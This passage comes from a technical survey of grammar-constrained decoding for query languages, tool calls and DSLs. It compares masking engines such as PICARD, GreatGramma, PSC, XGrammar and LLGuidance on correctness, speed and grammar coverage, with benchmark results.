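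Experiments on calls to software tools, which have fixed names and parameters much as queries do, fit this account. In *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ToolLLM, a model trained specifically to make such calls, and it still had a syntax error rate of over 20%. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had only the instructions in its prompt, exceeded 90% on some unfamiliar tools and solved none of the tasks. A mask built from the tools' documentation removed all the syntax errors and raised Mistral's accuracy to 52%. Apparently, Mistral could often choose the right tool but had failed to write the call correctly.

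In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to reduce errors in requests to web services. Adding the relevant documentation to the prompt reduced the number of invented addresses and arguments, while masking eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments.

### Origins of the method

Before 2021, some researchers forced models to write valid SQL by building them with a special architecture or vocabulary, which ruled out ordinary pre-trained models. Others let the model write freely and discarded invalid queries at the end, which required beams of 16 to 100 candidates.

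Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, moved the check into the beam search. At each step, PICARD takes the *k* most probable tokens for each unfinished candidate and passes them to an incremental parser that also has access to the schema. A token that fails gets a score of minus infinity. PICARD drops all tokens below the top *k* without checking them, so it isn't complete in the sense defined above. With *k* = 2 in the toy example, it would reject `filter`, keep `where` and drop `summarize` unchecked.

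Scholak and colleagues tested PICARD with a beam width of 4 and *k* = 2 on T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained on Spider. The share of queries that failed to run fell from 12% to 2%, and the remaining failures were searches that ended without a valid query. Execution accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.3% on the development questions and from 70.1% to 75.1% on the hidden test questions. Checking only finished candidates with the same parser helped much less, except with wide beams.

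*Synchromesh* (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to large general models with no special training in the task. Its central component is a completion engine, a program that takes a partial query and returns a pattern for everything that may come next. The engine can use context, such as the short names a query gives its tables. The decoder tests the whole vocabulary against this pattern, not just the top few tokens.

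On Spider, the constraint alone raised the share of queries that ran without error from 49% to 73% for GPT-3 and from 73% to 85% for Codex, OpenAI's model for code. Codex's execution accuracy rose less than half as much, from 56% to 61%, so many of the queries that the constraint made runnable still gave a wrong answer.

Both systems depended on code written for particular languages. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* replaced such code with a general method in which the user writes a grammar and an existing incremental parser determines the allowed tokens. The grammar can also change with each input, for example to allow only the names that are candidates for a given sentence.

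Its main test was to extract facts from text using only the names of 2.7 million entities and 888 relations in Wikidata. The F1 score combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of true facts that the model finds. The grammar raised LLaMA-33B's F1 score from 17.5 to 36.0, slightly above the 34.8 of GenIE, a smaller model trained for the task.

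## Matching model tokens to grammar symbols, and the software that does it

A model's tokens don't line up with a grammar's terminals, so one token can hold part of a terminal, exactly one terminal, or several. In the toy language, a model might write `summarize dcount(ip)` in the pieces `summar`, `ize`, ` d`, `count`, `(ip` and `)`. The piece `summar` is part of a keyword, while `(ip` holds an opening parenthesis and at least the beginning of a name. The checker has to accept or block each piece before the model generates the next one.

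An easy solution is to allow only tokens that fit inside a single terminal. The resulting queries are still legal, but the checker is incomplete because it blocks some legal tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) calls a token that covers several terminals a bridge token, and shows that blocking bridge tokens can seriously reduce accuracy. On school mathematics problems with answers in JSON, Mistral 7B got 41.5% right without a mask, 30.8% with a mask that blocked bridge tokens, and 41.8% with one that allowed them. The simpler mask forced the model to write its answers with tokens it would not otherwise have chosen, which also changed the probabilities of later tokens.

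Testing every token with the lexer and parser would handle bridge tokens correctly, but it would be slow because Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000. Practical engines therefore do part of the work before generation starts.

### GreatGramma step by step

Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, introduced GreatGramma, the algorithm whose correctness Bhat's group later proved. Bhat and colleagues explain it with a grammar for sums in parentheses, such as `1+2` or `(1+2)+3`:

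```
sum   ::= value | value "+" sum
value ::= NUMBER | "(" sum ")"
```

The model in this example has only nine tokens: `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `(`, `)`, a space, `1+` and `)+`.

The program first builds a lexer by turning the patterns for the terminals into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each character it reads. The state records which terminal is in progress. After reading `1`, the lexer is in its "number" state and reports nothing yet, because another digit could extend the number. If the next character is `+`, the number has ended, so the lexer reports `NUMBER` to the parser and moves to its "plus" state.

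The program builds a table with an entry for every combination of lexer state and token. Each entry lists the terminals the token would complete, followed by one terminal that the lexer could report next. From the "number" state, the token `+` completes a number and starts a plus sign, so its entry is `NUMBER +`. The token `2` completes nothing, since the number may continue, so its entry is just `NUMBER`. The bridge token `)+` completes the number and the closing parenthesis and starts a plus sign, so its entry is `NUMBER ) +`. The program then inverts the table to look up all the tokens that begin a given sequence of terminals.

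To match parentheses, the parser keeps a stack, a list that gains an item at each opening parenthesis and loses one at each closing parenthesis. Before generation, the program sorts the sequences in the table into three groups for each parser state. If the parser can read a sequence with an empty stack, it can read it with any stack, so the sequence is always legal. If even a simplified parser that ignores the stack can't read a sequence, it is never legal. Whether each remaining sequence is legal depends on which parentheses are open.

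At each generation step, the program starts the mask with the tokens that are always legal in the current state. It then tests the stack-dependent sequences against the actual stack, looks up the tokens for those that pass, and adds them to the mask.

The table below applies this to the texts `1` and `(1`. Both leave the lexer in its "number" state and the parser waiting for a value, so the sequences are identical and only the stack differs.

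| Token | Sequence | After `1` | After `(1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1`, `2`, `12` | `NUMBER` | legal | legal |
| `+`, `1+` | `NUMBER +` | legal | legal |
| `(` | `NUMBER (` | illegal | illegal |
| `)` | `NUMBER )` | illegal | legal |
| `)+` | `NUMBER ) +` | illegal | legal |

The parser has to test only the last two sequences during generation. In a real vocabulary the saving is much larger, because thousands of tokens share the same few sequences.

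The same procedure stops the invented function `count_distinct` in the toy language, even if the model writes it as two tokens, `count` and `_distinct`. After `summarize`, the token `count` is legal because it may be the keyword `count`. If `_distinct` followed, the lexer would read the whole word as a `NAME`, which the parser can't accept there, so the mask blocks `_distinct`. But the model has already written `count` and can only go on to `count()`, which is legal but computes something different.

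### What each engine prepares in advance

The main engines differ in how much of this work they do before generation and how much they leave for each step:

| Engine | Prepared in advance | Done at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Almost nothing for context-free grammars | Checks each token with the parser |
| DOMINO | For each lexer state, a tree of the terminal sequences that tokens can produce | Walks the tree and cuts off branches that the parser rejects |
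| SynCode | A table for all terminal sequences up to a fixed length, including those no token can produce | Looks up the sequences that the parser accepts |
| XGrammar | For each parser state, the tokens that are always or never legal | Runs the parser on the other tokens |
| GreatGramma | A table of the sequences that tokens can produce, sorted by parser state | Tests the stack-dependent sequences |
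| PSC | A complete mask for every class of parser stack | Reads the stack once and fetches the mask |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues developed the DOMINO engine. XGrammar originally worked on single characters, without a separate lexer, and its developers have since switched to a different type of parser. LLGuidance, another widely used engine, arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If a beginning is illegal, LLGuidance skips every token on that branch.

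*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* presents parser stack classification (PSC). It proves that, for any token, a finite automaton can recognise exactly the combinations of lexer state and parser stack after which the token is legal. PSC uses this result by building an automaton for each token and merging them all into one. The merged automaton reads the current stack and ends in a state with a precomputed mask of the legal tokens.

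In the example of sums, the lexer's "number" state needs only two masks, one that blocks `)` and `)+` when no parenthesis is open and one that allows them when at least one is. A vocabulary with the token `))` would need a third mask, for stacks with two or more open parentheses. PSC never tests individual tokens or sequences during generation, so the size of the vocabulary doesn't affect its speed. But it requires a deterministic grammar, meaning the parser never has to follow two readings at once. Most programming languages and JSON formats can meet this condition.

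### Engine bugs

Exact engines don't all compute the same mask for the same grammar in practice, though in theory they should. Park and colleagues tested engines on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python, each with 353 to 520 rules. They fed five handwritten programs per language through each engine and computed the mask at every token. With all three vocabularies tested, SynCode blocked a token that the Go programs needed. XGrammar couldn't compile the Java grammar, and on the other two it crashed or went into an endless loop.

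Park and colleagues suspect that SynCode's error comes from the fixed length of its sequences. The PSC paper describes the opposite error. SynCode checks only the first two terminals in a token, so it can allow a token whose later terminals are illegal. The same shortcut may therefore have caused SynCode both to reject legal tokens and to allow illegal ones.

Results had improved by August 2026. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* tests newer versions on 1,000 real SQL texts that an ordinary parser had accepted. With Llama 3's vocabulary, LLGuidance and PSC accepted 99.9% of them, XGrammar 99.7% and GreatGramma 97.1%. Formatron accepted only 67.0%, mainly because it rejected column aliases, the names a query gives to its result columns. LLGuidance rejected the Go grammar as too complex. SynCode isn't in the comparison because it blocked correct tokens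 too often.

The SQL test contains no faulty queries, so it shows only whether an engine blocks legal text. An engine that allowed every token would have scored 100%. The paper's JSON test is more informative because it has 2,072 faulty samples alongside 1,337 valid ones. The four engines that completed it handled at least 99.6% correctly. There is no comparable measurement of how much illegal text an engine lets through for query languages.

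### What the Lean proof covers

The end-of-text bug that Bhat and colleagues found in GreatGramma is a fault in the lexer. To let the model stop before it has written anything, the published construction allows the end-of-text token whenever the automaton is in its start state. This works unless the automaton returns to that state in the middle of a terminal, as it does for the pattern `(ab)*a` (any number of `ab` pairs followed by a final `a`). After `ab`, the automaton is back in its start state, so the model may stop even though the terminal still lacks its final `a`.

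Names, numbers and ordinary quoted strings have no such loop, so an unclosed string like `"fai` would not trigger the bug. Bhat and colleagues fixed it by adding a separate start state that the lexer can't re-enter halfway through a terminal.

The table needs only one terminal of lookahead because the proof assumes that whitespace can separate any two terminals. Once that terminal is complete, the model can always write a separator, and the lexer can then start any other terminal. Without this assumption, the program might have to consider infinitely many sequences.

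The assumption is that the separator never occurs inside another terminal and that the parser ignores it. Python and YAML can fail the second condition. Query languages mostly ignore layout, but they can still fail the first, because a quoted string may contain spaces, which rules out the space as a separator. To demonstrate the proof, Bhat and colleagues use a grammar for a simple form of JSON in which the separator is a line break. If a SQL grammar allows line breaks inside quoted strings, its author would have to choose another separator or forbid those strings.

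The theorem applies to a checker written in Lean, not to the Python program that Park and colleagues timed or to any commercial engine. Bhat and colleagues wrote one part of the verified checker for clarity rather than speed, and its running time can grow exponentially. Extending the guarantee to a new grammar also requires proving that its lexer and parser meet the conditions. Nobody has yet done this for a full query language, so the soundness of a deployed query generator still depends on ordinary testing.

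### Speed

Masking costs time twice, once when the engine processes a new grammar and again at every token. Park and colleagues measured both for Llama 3's vocabulary and their three programming languages:

| Engine | Preprocessing | Mask computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2–5 seconds | 13–14 seconds |
| SynCode (Java and Python only for the per-token time) | 37–46 minutes | 49–71 milliseconds |
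| GreatGramma | 1.8–2.8 minutes | 21–30 milliseconds |

Outlines starts almost at once but would need about ten minutes for a 45-token query. SynCode's long preparation is acceptable for a grammar that never changes, but a grammar that lists a company's tables and fields needs preprocessing again every time a customer or column is added.

The 2026 comparison of newer engines, again with Llama 3's vocabulary, gives these average times per token:

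| Engine | SQL | JSON with a given schema |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 325 ms | 26 ms |
| Formatron | 304 ms | failed |
| GreatGramma | 21 ms | 8.6 ms |
| LLGuidance | 0.83 ms | 0.073 ms |
| PSC | 0.0026 ms | 0.0023 ms |

PSC was about 300 times faster than LLGuidance on SQL, but preparing the SQL grammar took 78 minutes and 255 GiB of memory. According to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, a user of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 would have to generate SQL for about 47 minutes before the time saved made up for the preparation. The finished tables take only 59 MiB on disk, so a model's developer could prepare them once for a common dialect and publish them. For a typical JSON schema, preparation took about half a minute.

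Whether a fraction of a millisecond matters depends on how long the model takes. Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of complete systems, in tokens per second, on SQL and on TileLang, the language for graphics-chip programs. They compared generation without a mask, with XGrammar alone, and with their own system, which runs on top of XGrammar and also restricts names to those available at that point. The batch size is the number of outputs the model generates at once.

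| Model | Task | Batch size | No mask | XGrammar | Name-aware mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SQL | 1 | 5.22 | 5.22 | 4.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SQL | 32 | 161 | 160 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | TileLang | 1 | 5.21 | 5.21 | 4.65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | TileLang | 32 | 159 | 158 | 140 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SQL | 1 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SQL | 32 | 2,374 | 2,009 | 1,663 |
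| Qwen3-0.6B | TileLang | 1 | 87.9 | 86.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | TileLang | 32 | 2,370 | 2,126 | 1,771 |

XGrammar alone reduced the large model's speed by less than 1%. It reduced the small model's speed by about 2% with one output at a time and by 10% to 15% with 32 at a time. The name-aware mask ran 10.6% to 17.8% slower than XGrammar alone because the system has to build and compile new pieces of grammar during generation.

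Grammar size probably explains why these results differ so much from the 325 milliseconds that XGrammar needed per SQL token in the other comparison. Qwen3-0.6B produces a token every 11 milliseconds, so a mask that took 325 milliseconds would have slowed it roughly thirtyfold. Zhang and colleagues used small grammar fragments for particular kinds of query, whereas the other test used a general SQL grammar translated by hand into XGrammar's format. An engine's speed on one grammar is therefore a poor guide to its speed on another.

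### Who can use a mask today

The engine has to change the model's probabilities before each token, so only whoever runs the model can apply it. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines have the widest choice of engines. llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models, accepts custom grammars in an extension of BNF documented in its *GBNF Guide*. The PSC comparison left llama.cpp out because its masks were too slow for large test sets. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* lists JSON Schemas, grammars and regular expressions among the accepted formats. XGrammar can also leave the model unconstrained until a specified piece of text appears, so that the model can write an explanation first and the mask applies only to the query.

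Larger installations often use vLLM, which serves a model to many users at once. Zhang and colleagues measured XGrammar running inside vLLM, and LLGuidance and PSC were also run inside it for the PSC comparison.

Customers of a hosted model can constrain its output only in the ways the provider supports. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes two ways to constrain a call to a tool. The more common one uses a JSON Schema, which specifies the fields a piece of JSON must have and the values each may take. The other is a "custom tool", which takes plain text that the developer can constrain with a regular expression or a context-free grammar. OpenAI enforces these grammars with LLGuidance. A developer could define a tool that runs log searches and supply the grammar of the toy language for its input. The grammar applies only to the text the model sends to the tool, not to the rest of its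 reply.

The guide recommends keeping grammars simple and warns that the service may reject one that is too complex. The format is a variant of Lark, a notation from a Python parsing library, but it lacks several of Lark's features. These include priorities between terminals, which a grammar may use to distinguish keywords from names. The guide also advises against a general rule to skip whitespace, which most published query-language grammars have. An existing SQL grammar would probably need rewriting before the service accepted it.

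A developer who supplies a JSON Schema to OpenAI's API but never checks the strict setting may have no constraint in place. In strict mode, OpenAI guarantees that the call matches the schema, provided the schema marks every field as required and forbids extra ones. If the developer doesn't set the mode, one of the company's two interfaces tries to convert the schema to strict form and, if that fails, doesn't enforce it. The call still goes through, with `strict: false` in the response. The other interface doesn't enforce schemas unless the developer asks for it.

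### Filling in a JSON tree instead

A JSON Schema can't describe the syntax of a query language, but it can describe the parts of a query. The developer defines a JSON format with a place for each part and lists the permitted names at each place. The model fills in the JSON, and an ordinary program turns it into query text. This works with any service that enforces a JSON Schema. For the failed logins, the model would write:

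```
{"table": "logins",
 "stages": [
   {"op": "where", "field": "result", "test": "==", "value": "fail"},
   {"op": "summarize", "function": "dcount", "of": "ip", "by": "user"}]}
```

The program then produces the correct query:

```
logins | where result == "fail" | summarize dcount(ip) by user
```

In the schema, `op` can only be `where`, `extend` or `summarize`, `function` can only be `count` or `dcount`, and `field`, `of` and `by` can only be one of the four real fields, so the model cannot write `filter`, `status` or `count_distinct`. Since the program writes the keywords and punctuation, it can also put quotation marks around names that need them, such as BIRD's table `order`.

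In *Graph Queries from Natural Language using Constrained Language Models and Visual Editing*, Kantz, Lengauer and colleagues (2025) built such a system for knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. Their JSON describes a small graph in which each node has a class, such as person or university, and each connection has a link type, such as "child" or "alma mater". A program converts the finished graph into SPARQL.

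DBpedia, one of the databases used, has hundreds of classes and many more kinds of link, so the system generates the graph twice. The first time, the grammar fixes only the JSON format and leaves the names open. A search program then finds the real classes and link types closest in meaning to the names the model wrote, so even an invented name is useful. The second time, the grammar allows only those candidates.

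The lists don't prevent every illegal combination, because the grammar can't check whether a link type is allowed between the classes of the two nodes it connects. After generation, Kantz and colleagues' program reverses any link that points the wrong way and deletes any that fits in neither direction. The resulting SPARQL is always valid, but a deleted link may have been a condition that the user asked for. The user can see the graph in a visual editor and restore the condition, but an automatic pipeline wouldn't have this safeguard.

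A JSON tree can also express only what its designer planned for. The example format has no place for a nested calculation such as `hourofday(time)`, and its fixed list of fields excludes `hour`, a name that the query would create with `extend`. The graph of Kantz and colleagues consists of classes and links, with no place for a count. A developer can add such features one at a time, but each addition makes the schema more like a full grammar of the query language, and the developer has to decide what to include, just as the author of a grammar does.

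## Writing a grammar that fits the dialect

A mask can only enforce the grammar that somebody supplies, and that grammar may leave out syntax that the database accepts or allow syntax that it rejects.

Suppose the database behind the toy language also accepts `!=` ("is not equal to"), but the author of the grammar forgot it. An analyst asks for logins that did not succeed, and the model would normally write this:

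```
logins | where result != "ok"
```

Without the mask, the model would have correctly written `result != "ok"`. The mask blocks `!=` after `result` and leaves `==`, `<` and `>`, so the model picks `==` and may well still continue with `"ok"`. The query then runs without an error but returns the successful logins, the opposite of the request.

Suppose the author adapted a KQL grammar and left `filter` in the list of stages. The mask then allows `logins | filter result == "fail"`, which the database rejects. The query is in $L(G)$, which is what the mask guarantees, but `filter` is still invented syntax in this dialect.

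The grammar $G$ is too narrow when $L(G)$ omits some queries in $L$, the set of queries that the database can parse, and too wide when $L(G)$ contains queries outside $L$. A grammar can be both. Coverage, the share of valid and useful queries that the grammar can express, measures only whether it is too narrow.

### What missing syntax costs

Chermsirivatana and MacCormick measured the effect of a narrow grammar. They gave the 1,034 Spider questions to four Qwen2.5 models, all compressed to 4-bit precision, and decoded greedily with and without a mask. Their grammar also restricted names to the tables and columns of the database in question. Execution accuracy came out as follows:

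| Model size | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.135 | 0.139 |
| 1.5B | 0.326 | 0.351 |
| 3B | 0.477 | 0.445 |
| 7B | 0.643 | 0.600 |

The mask helped the 1.5B model but harmed the 3B and 7B models. At 3B it corrected 25 wrong answers and made 58 right ones wrong, and at 7B it corrected 28 and made 73 wrong. The differences at all three sizes are statistically significant (p = 0.023 at 1.5B and below 0.001 at 3B and 7B). The gain at 0.5B was about four questions.

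To find the cause, Chermsirivatana and MacCormick looked at the questions where the 3B model's masked and unmasked queries differed, and parsed the unmasked ones with their grammar. It rejected all 400 that they could test. Many of the 400 were wrong anyway, but those that had answered the question correctly had also run on the database, and a separate parser confirmed that they were valid SQLite. The grammar lacked several common constructs:

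- lists of values after `IN`, as in `country IN ('France', 'Spain')`, where it allowed only a subquery
- `IS NOT NULL`
- outer joins, which keep rows that have no match in the other table
- freely chosen short names for tables, such as `s` for `singer`

A larger model makes fewer syntax errors for the mask to correct, but it still uses these constructs. The masked and unmasked queries were identical for 60.4% of questions with the 3B model and only 52.5% with the 7B model, so the mask changed almost half of the larger model's queries. Most of these roughly 490 changes did not affect whether the query was correct. Presumably the model often wrote an equivalent query, for instance by using a table's full name.

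With greedy decoding, the constraint doesn't change a query that the grammar accepts, so a grammar that covered everything SQLite accepts could not have made any correct query wrong.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* reports a better result on the same questions, also with greedy decoding. A SQL grammar raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 23.1% to 24.9% and of Gemma 3 270M from 0.4% to 1.4%. Qwen2.5 0.5B went from 21.1% to 21.2%, a difference of about one question. All of Llama's gain came from questions rated easy or medium in Spider.

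The two experiments differ in both the models and the grammar. The three models that gained are all small, and Chermsirivatana and MacCormick's mask did no harm at that size either. The PSC researchers had also first repaired their grammar, which came from SynCode and rejected some valid queries because it couldn't parse `NOT` in a condition. Neither team tested a repaired grammar on a 3B or 7B model. A complete grammar should remove the losses at those sizes, but it might not add much, because the larger models make fewer syntax errors.

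*BenchCLAMP*, an older benchmark (Roy, Thomson and colleagues, 2022), shows a similar decline in the benefit. It compared decoding with and without a grammar for five models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on several tasks, including Spider. With 500 training examples, the grammar raised scores by 2.7 points on average. With the full training data, it added less than 1 point, which suggests that the models had learned most of the rules themselves. On Spider, the gain for the largest model fell from 2.2 to 1.4 points.

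In some set-ups the grammar lowered the score, which Roy and colleagues blame on incomplete coverage. They define coverage as the share of reference answers that the grammar can produce. Their results with full training data partly support this explanation. On a calendar language with 99.6% coverage, all five models scored higher with the grammar. On a language for digital-assistant commands, with 96.6% coverage, four of the five scored lower. But on CoSQL, a conversational relative of Spider, one model lost between 1.1 and 1.8 points despite 99.4% coverage.

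Coverage of reference answers can be misleading, because a model may write a correct query in a form the reference doesn't use. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick's method gives a more direct test. Before switching on the mask, a developer can let the model answer a few hundred questions freely, run the queries, and check whether the grammar parses those that ran. Any query the database accepts but the grammar rejects points to a missing rule.

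### Syntax from another dialect

Cypher is a query language for graph databases. It has a public specification, openCypher, but the database Neo4j has its own version. In *Extending Confidence-Based Text2Cypher with Grammar and Schema Aware Filtering*, Ozsoy (2026) had models write several candidate queries for each of 789 questions and discarded those that a public openCypher grammar couldn't parse. With Gemma 2 9B, between 43 and 74 of the final queries still caused a syntax error in Neo4j, depending on the settings.

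Ozsoy, who works for Neo4j, attributes these errors partly to the difference between the two versions. `GROUP BY` and `BETWEEN`, for example, pass the openCypher check, but Neo4j doesn't support them. Both are ordinary SQL, so a model could easily carry them over into Cypher. Ozsoy checked finished queries instead of masking tokens, but a mask built from the same grammar would also have allowed both keywords.

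This fault is easier to find than missing syntax, because the database reports it. If a masked query is complete and the database still rejects its syntax, either the grammar allows something it shouldn't or the engine has a bug.

### Function names as a closed list

Grammars written for ordinary parsing often describe a function call as any name followed by arguments:

```
call ::= NAME "(" arguments ")"
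```

A rule that accepts any identifier as a function name works in a parser because the database later checks whether the function exists. In a mask, the same rule lets the model invent function names. A toy grammar with this rule would accept `count_distinct(ip)`, and a SQLite grammar would accept `YEAR(x)`, which SQLite doesn't have. The grammar therefore needs a closed list of function names.

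A pattern for plausible function names would not be enough, because it would also accept invented ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of `_mm512_div_epi32`, which does not exist in a library of low-level processor instructions. A model would write it because it looks like the names of the library's real functions.

The original toy grammar spells out `count`, `dcount` and `hourofday`, each with its own arguments, so it also blocks `count(ip)`, because `count` takes no argument. Zhang and colleagues do the same on a larger scale for FFmpeg, a program that processes audio and video. They take the filter names from the program's own listing, along with each filter's options and the values that some options allow. For example, the `duration` option of the filter that mixes sound tracks can only be `longest`, `shortest` or `first`.

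Such a list is valid for one version of one product. After an upgrade, an old list blocks newly added functions and still allows removed ones. Where a database can list its own functions, the developer can regenerate this part of the grammar after every upgrade. That listing may also include functions the company has defined itself, which the vendor's documentation can't cover.

### Handwritten and published grammars

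Writing a grammar by hand is practical for a small language. The toy language needs five rules, but a full SQL dialect needs far more, and even a basic operator can be missed, as `NOT` was in SynCode's grammar.

Published grammar files save much of this work. The largest collection belongs to ANTLR, a tool that generates parsers from grammars. Roy and colleagues took their SQL grammar from this collection and added the table and column names of each Spider database. Ozsoy's openCypher grammar also came from it. But a published file may not match the version of the query language that a product uses, so it needs the tests described above.

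The vendor's own parser is a better authority. Muzammil and colleagues used Microsoft's KQL parser to check finished queries. But such a parser is a program, and a masking engine needs a grammar in its own format. A developer can still test a grammar against the vendor's parser by giving both the same queries and looking for disagreements.

A grammar that covers only part of the dialect can work better than one that covers all of it. Roy and colleagues' largest model scored 72.2% on Spider for exact matches with the reference query, while PICARD scored 75.5%. They suspect their general SQL grammar was partly responsible, because Spider's questions use only a small fraction of SQL, and they expect a more restrictive grammar to do better. Leaving syntax out can also make a tool safer. If the tool should only read data, omitting `DELETE` statements from its grammar prevents the model from writing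 them.

### Learning a grammar from examples

If no grammar exists, a program can derive one from correct queries. Roy and colleagues did this for two languages used in digital assistants. Their program gave each type of expression in the training data its own non-terminal and turned each observed combination into a rule. The table shows how many answers a 770-million-parameter model got right after training on 500 or 5,000 examples.

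| Language | Training examples | No mask | Grammar from the same examples | Grammar from the full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMCalFlow | 500 | 42.6% | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| SMCalFlow | 5,000 | 71.5% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| TreeDST | 500 | 59.6% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| TreeDST | 5,000 | 86.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

A grammar built from 500 examples gave more than half of the benefit, and one built from 5,000 gave all of it. These languages have a regular, bracketed structure, so the result may not carry over to SQL.

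Zhang and colleagues use a language model to generalise from much smaller collections. Suppose a company has saved these two queries:

```
logins | where result == "fail" | summarize dcount(ip) by user
logins | where result == "ok" | summarize dcount(user) by ip
```

A program lines them up and finds three places where they differ: the result value, the counted field and the grouping field. A strong language model then infers what belongs in each place and proposes a piece of grammar. It might conclude that the last two places always hold a table field.

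Before anyone uses the proposed grammar, the program checks that it accepts the saved queries and rejects faulty variants that the program generates, such as one with `status` in place of `ip`. The test uses the same grammar object that later produces the mask, so both apply the same rules.

Zhang and colleagues derive rules for only one part of a program at a time, because deriving the grammar of a whole language is much harder. The test also can't show that the examples were representative. Neither saved query contains `extend` or `count`, so a grammar derived from them could pass the test and still block most of the toy language.

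### Letting the model choose a smaller grammar

Wang and colleagues have the model select the rules it needs before it writes anything, a method they call grammar prompting. Each example in the prompt consists of a question, the smallest grammar that can produce the answer, and the answer itself. A parser creates these small grammars automatically by recording which rules of the full grammar each answer uses. For the question about failed logins, the small grammar would be:

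```
query     ::= NAME stage*
stage     ::= "|" "where" value compare value
            | "|" "summarize" aggregate "by" NAME
aggregate ::= "dcount" "(" NAME ")"
value     ::= NAME | STRING
compare   ::= "=="
```

Given a new question, the model first writes a small grammar of this kind and then a query that follows it. In this example, it must choose between `count` and `dcount` before it starts the query.

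Wang and colleagues tested the method with Codex, which they could access only through an API, so they let it write a whole program and then looked for the first illegal word. If they found one, they cut the program back to that point, had Codex choose among the legal continuations, and let it continue from there. The table gives execution accuracy with 32 examples in the prompt, for questions about US geography (GeoQuery) and coloured blocks (Overnight).

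| Method | GeoQuery | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 81.5% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary examples, full grammar enforced | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Grammar prompting, nothing enforced | 87.5% | 57.4% |
| Grammar prompting, both steps enforced | 88.9% | 60.9% |
| Correct small grammar supplied and enforced | 96.8% | 96.5% |

Enforcing the full grammar made almost no difference. On GeoQuery, most of the improvement came from having Codex write out the rules first, and enforcement added only 1.4 points. In preliminary experiments, putting the full grammar in the prompt without the small grammars didn't help either.

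The method helped most with functions that were missing from the examples. On GeoQuery questions that needed such functions, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 90.8%. The GeoQuery prompt for this method also contained the full grammar, which lists those functions, so part of the gain probably came from having their names in the prompt.

If the model leaves a necessary rule out of its small grammar, enforcing that grammar makes the correct query impossible. This is the same problem as before with a narrow grammar, except that the model now writes a new grammar for each question. The last row of the table gives an upper limit on what better rule selection could achieve. This limit is generous because the smallest grammar for the correct answer reveals much of that answer.

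### Checking rules about meaning

The toy grammar accepts nested calls to `hourofday`, and it also accepts `hourofday(user)`, although a user is not a time. A more detailed grammar could exclude both by separating times from other values. But rules about the structure as a whole, such as a requirement that a chain of steps never loops back on itself, are difficult or impossible to express in a context-free grammar.

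*Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) adds such rules through a metamodel, which formally describes the kinds of elements in a language and how they may connect. The language model writes under an ordinary grammar mask. Whenever it finishes an element, a program translates that element into facts, and a solver checks whether the unfinished output can still be completed consistently. If it can't, the decoder deletes the element and tries again from the last good point. After 50 failed attempts, it continues with the grammar alone.

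The tests covered six open-weight models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and four languages, two for describing diagrams and two that run like queries. On average, the method raised the share of consistent outputs by 23 percentage points compared with no mask and by 8 compared with the grammar alone.

Using the grammar alone sometimes gave worse results than using no mask. CLEVR is a language for questions about the objects in a picture, and its metamodel comes with 17 additional rules. Without a mask, 64.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's CLEVR programs were consistent and 58.0% of its answers were correct. With the grammar, these shares fell to 58.2% and 52.0%. With the metamodel, they rose to 77.0% and 65.7%. As in the Spider experiment, the grammar could do little to help a capable model, because 93.1% of Llama's unmasked programs already had valid syntax.

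GPT-5.5, which Chen and colleagues could test only without these constraints, answered 82.2% of CLEVR questions correctly, more than any of the constrained models. But about 17% of its programs broke the language's rules.

Checking takes little time, but the repeated attempts can be slow. On CLEVR, the method took about seven times as long as the grammar mask for the smallest model and less than twice as long for the 70B model. Someone has to write the metamodel and its rules in addition to the grammar.

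### Templates from past queries

The narrowest useful grammar allows only one query, with blanks for the values. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, build such grammars from questions that an expert has already answered in SQL. Their system, TeCoD, replaces the constants in each past query with blanks and stores the result as a template. In the toy language, a template might look like this:

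```
logins | where result == [string] | summarize dcount(ip) by user
```

For each new question, TeCoD searches for similar past questions, and a small trained model checks whether the best match fits. If it does, the mask enforces the template and the language model fills in only the blanks. Otherwise, the language model writes the query without a template.

The approach depends on how often questions recur. Jivani and colleagues found that 30% of queries in a large bank's records had a structure that occurred only once. They estimate that more than half of all queries would have matched an earlier one.

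The main test used BIRD questions and a past version of each, which a language model created with different constants and wording. The table shows execution accuracy on these questions, all of which had a matching template in the store.

| Model | Question only | Similar past queries in prompt | Template in prompt | Template enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 40.9% | 50.7% | 54.6% | 86.9% |
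| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8% | 73.9% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| XiYanSQL 14B | 55.7% | 79.9% | 90.4% | 88.1% |

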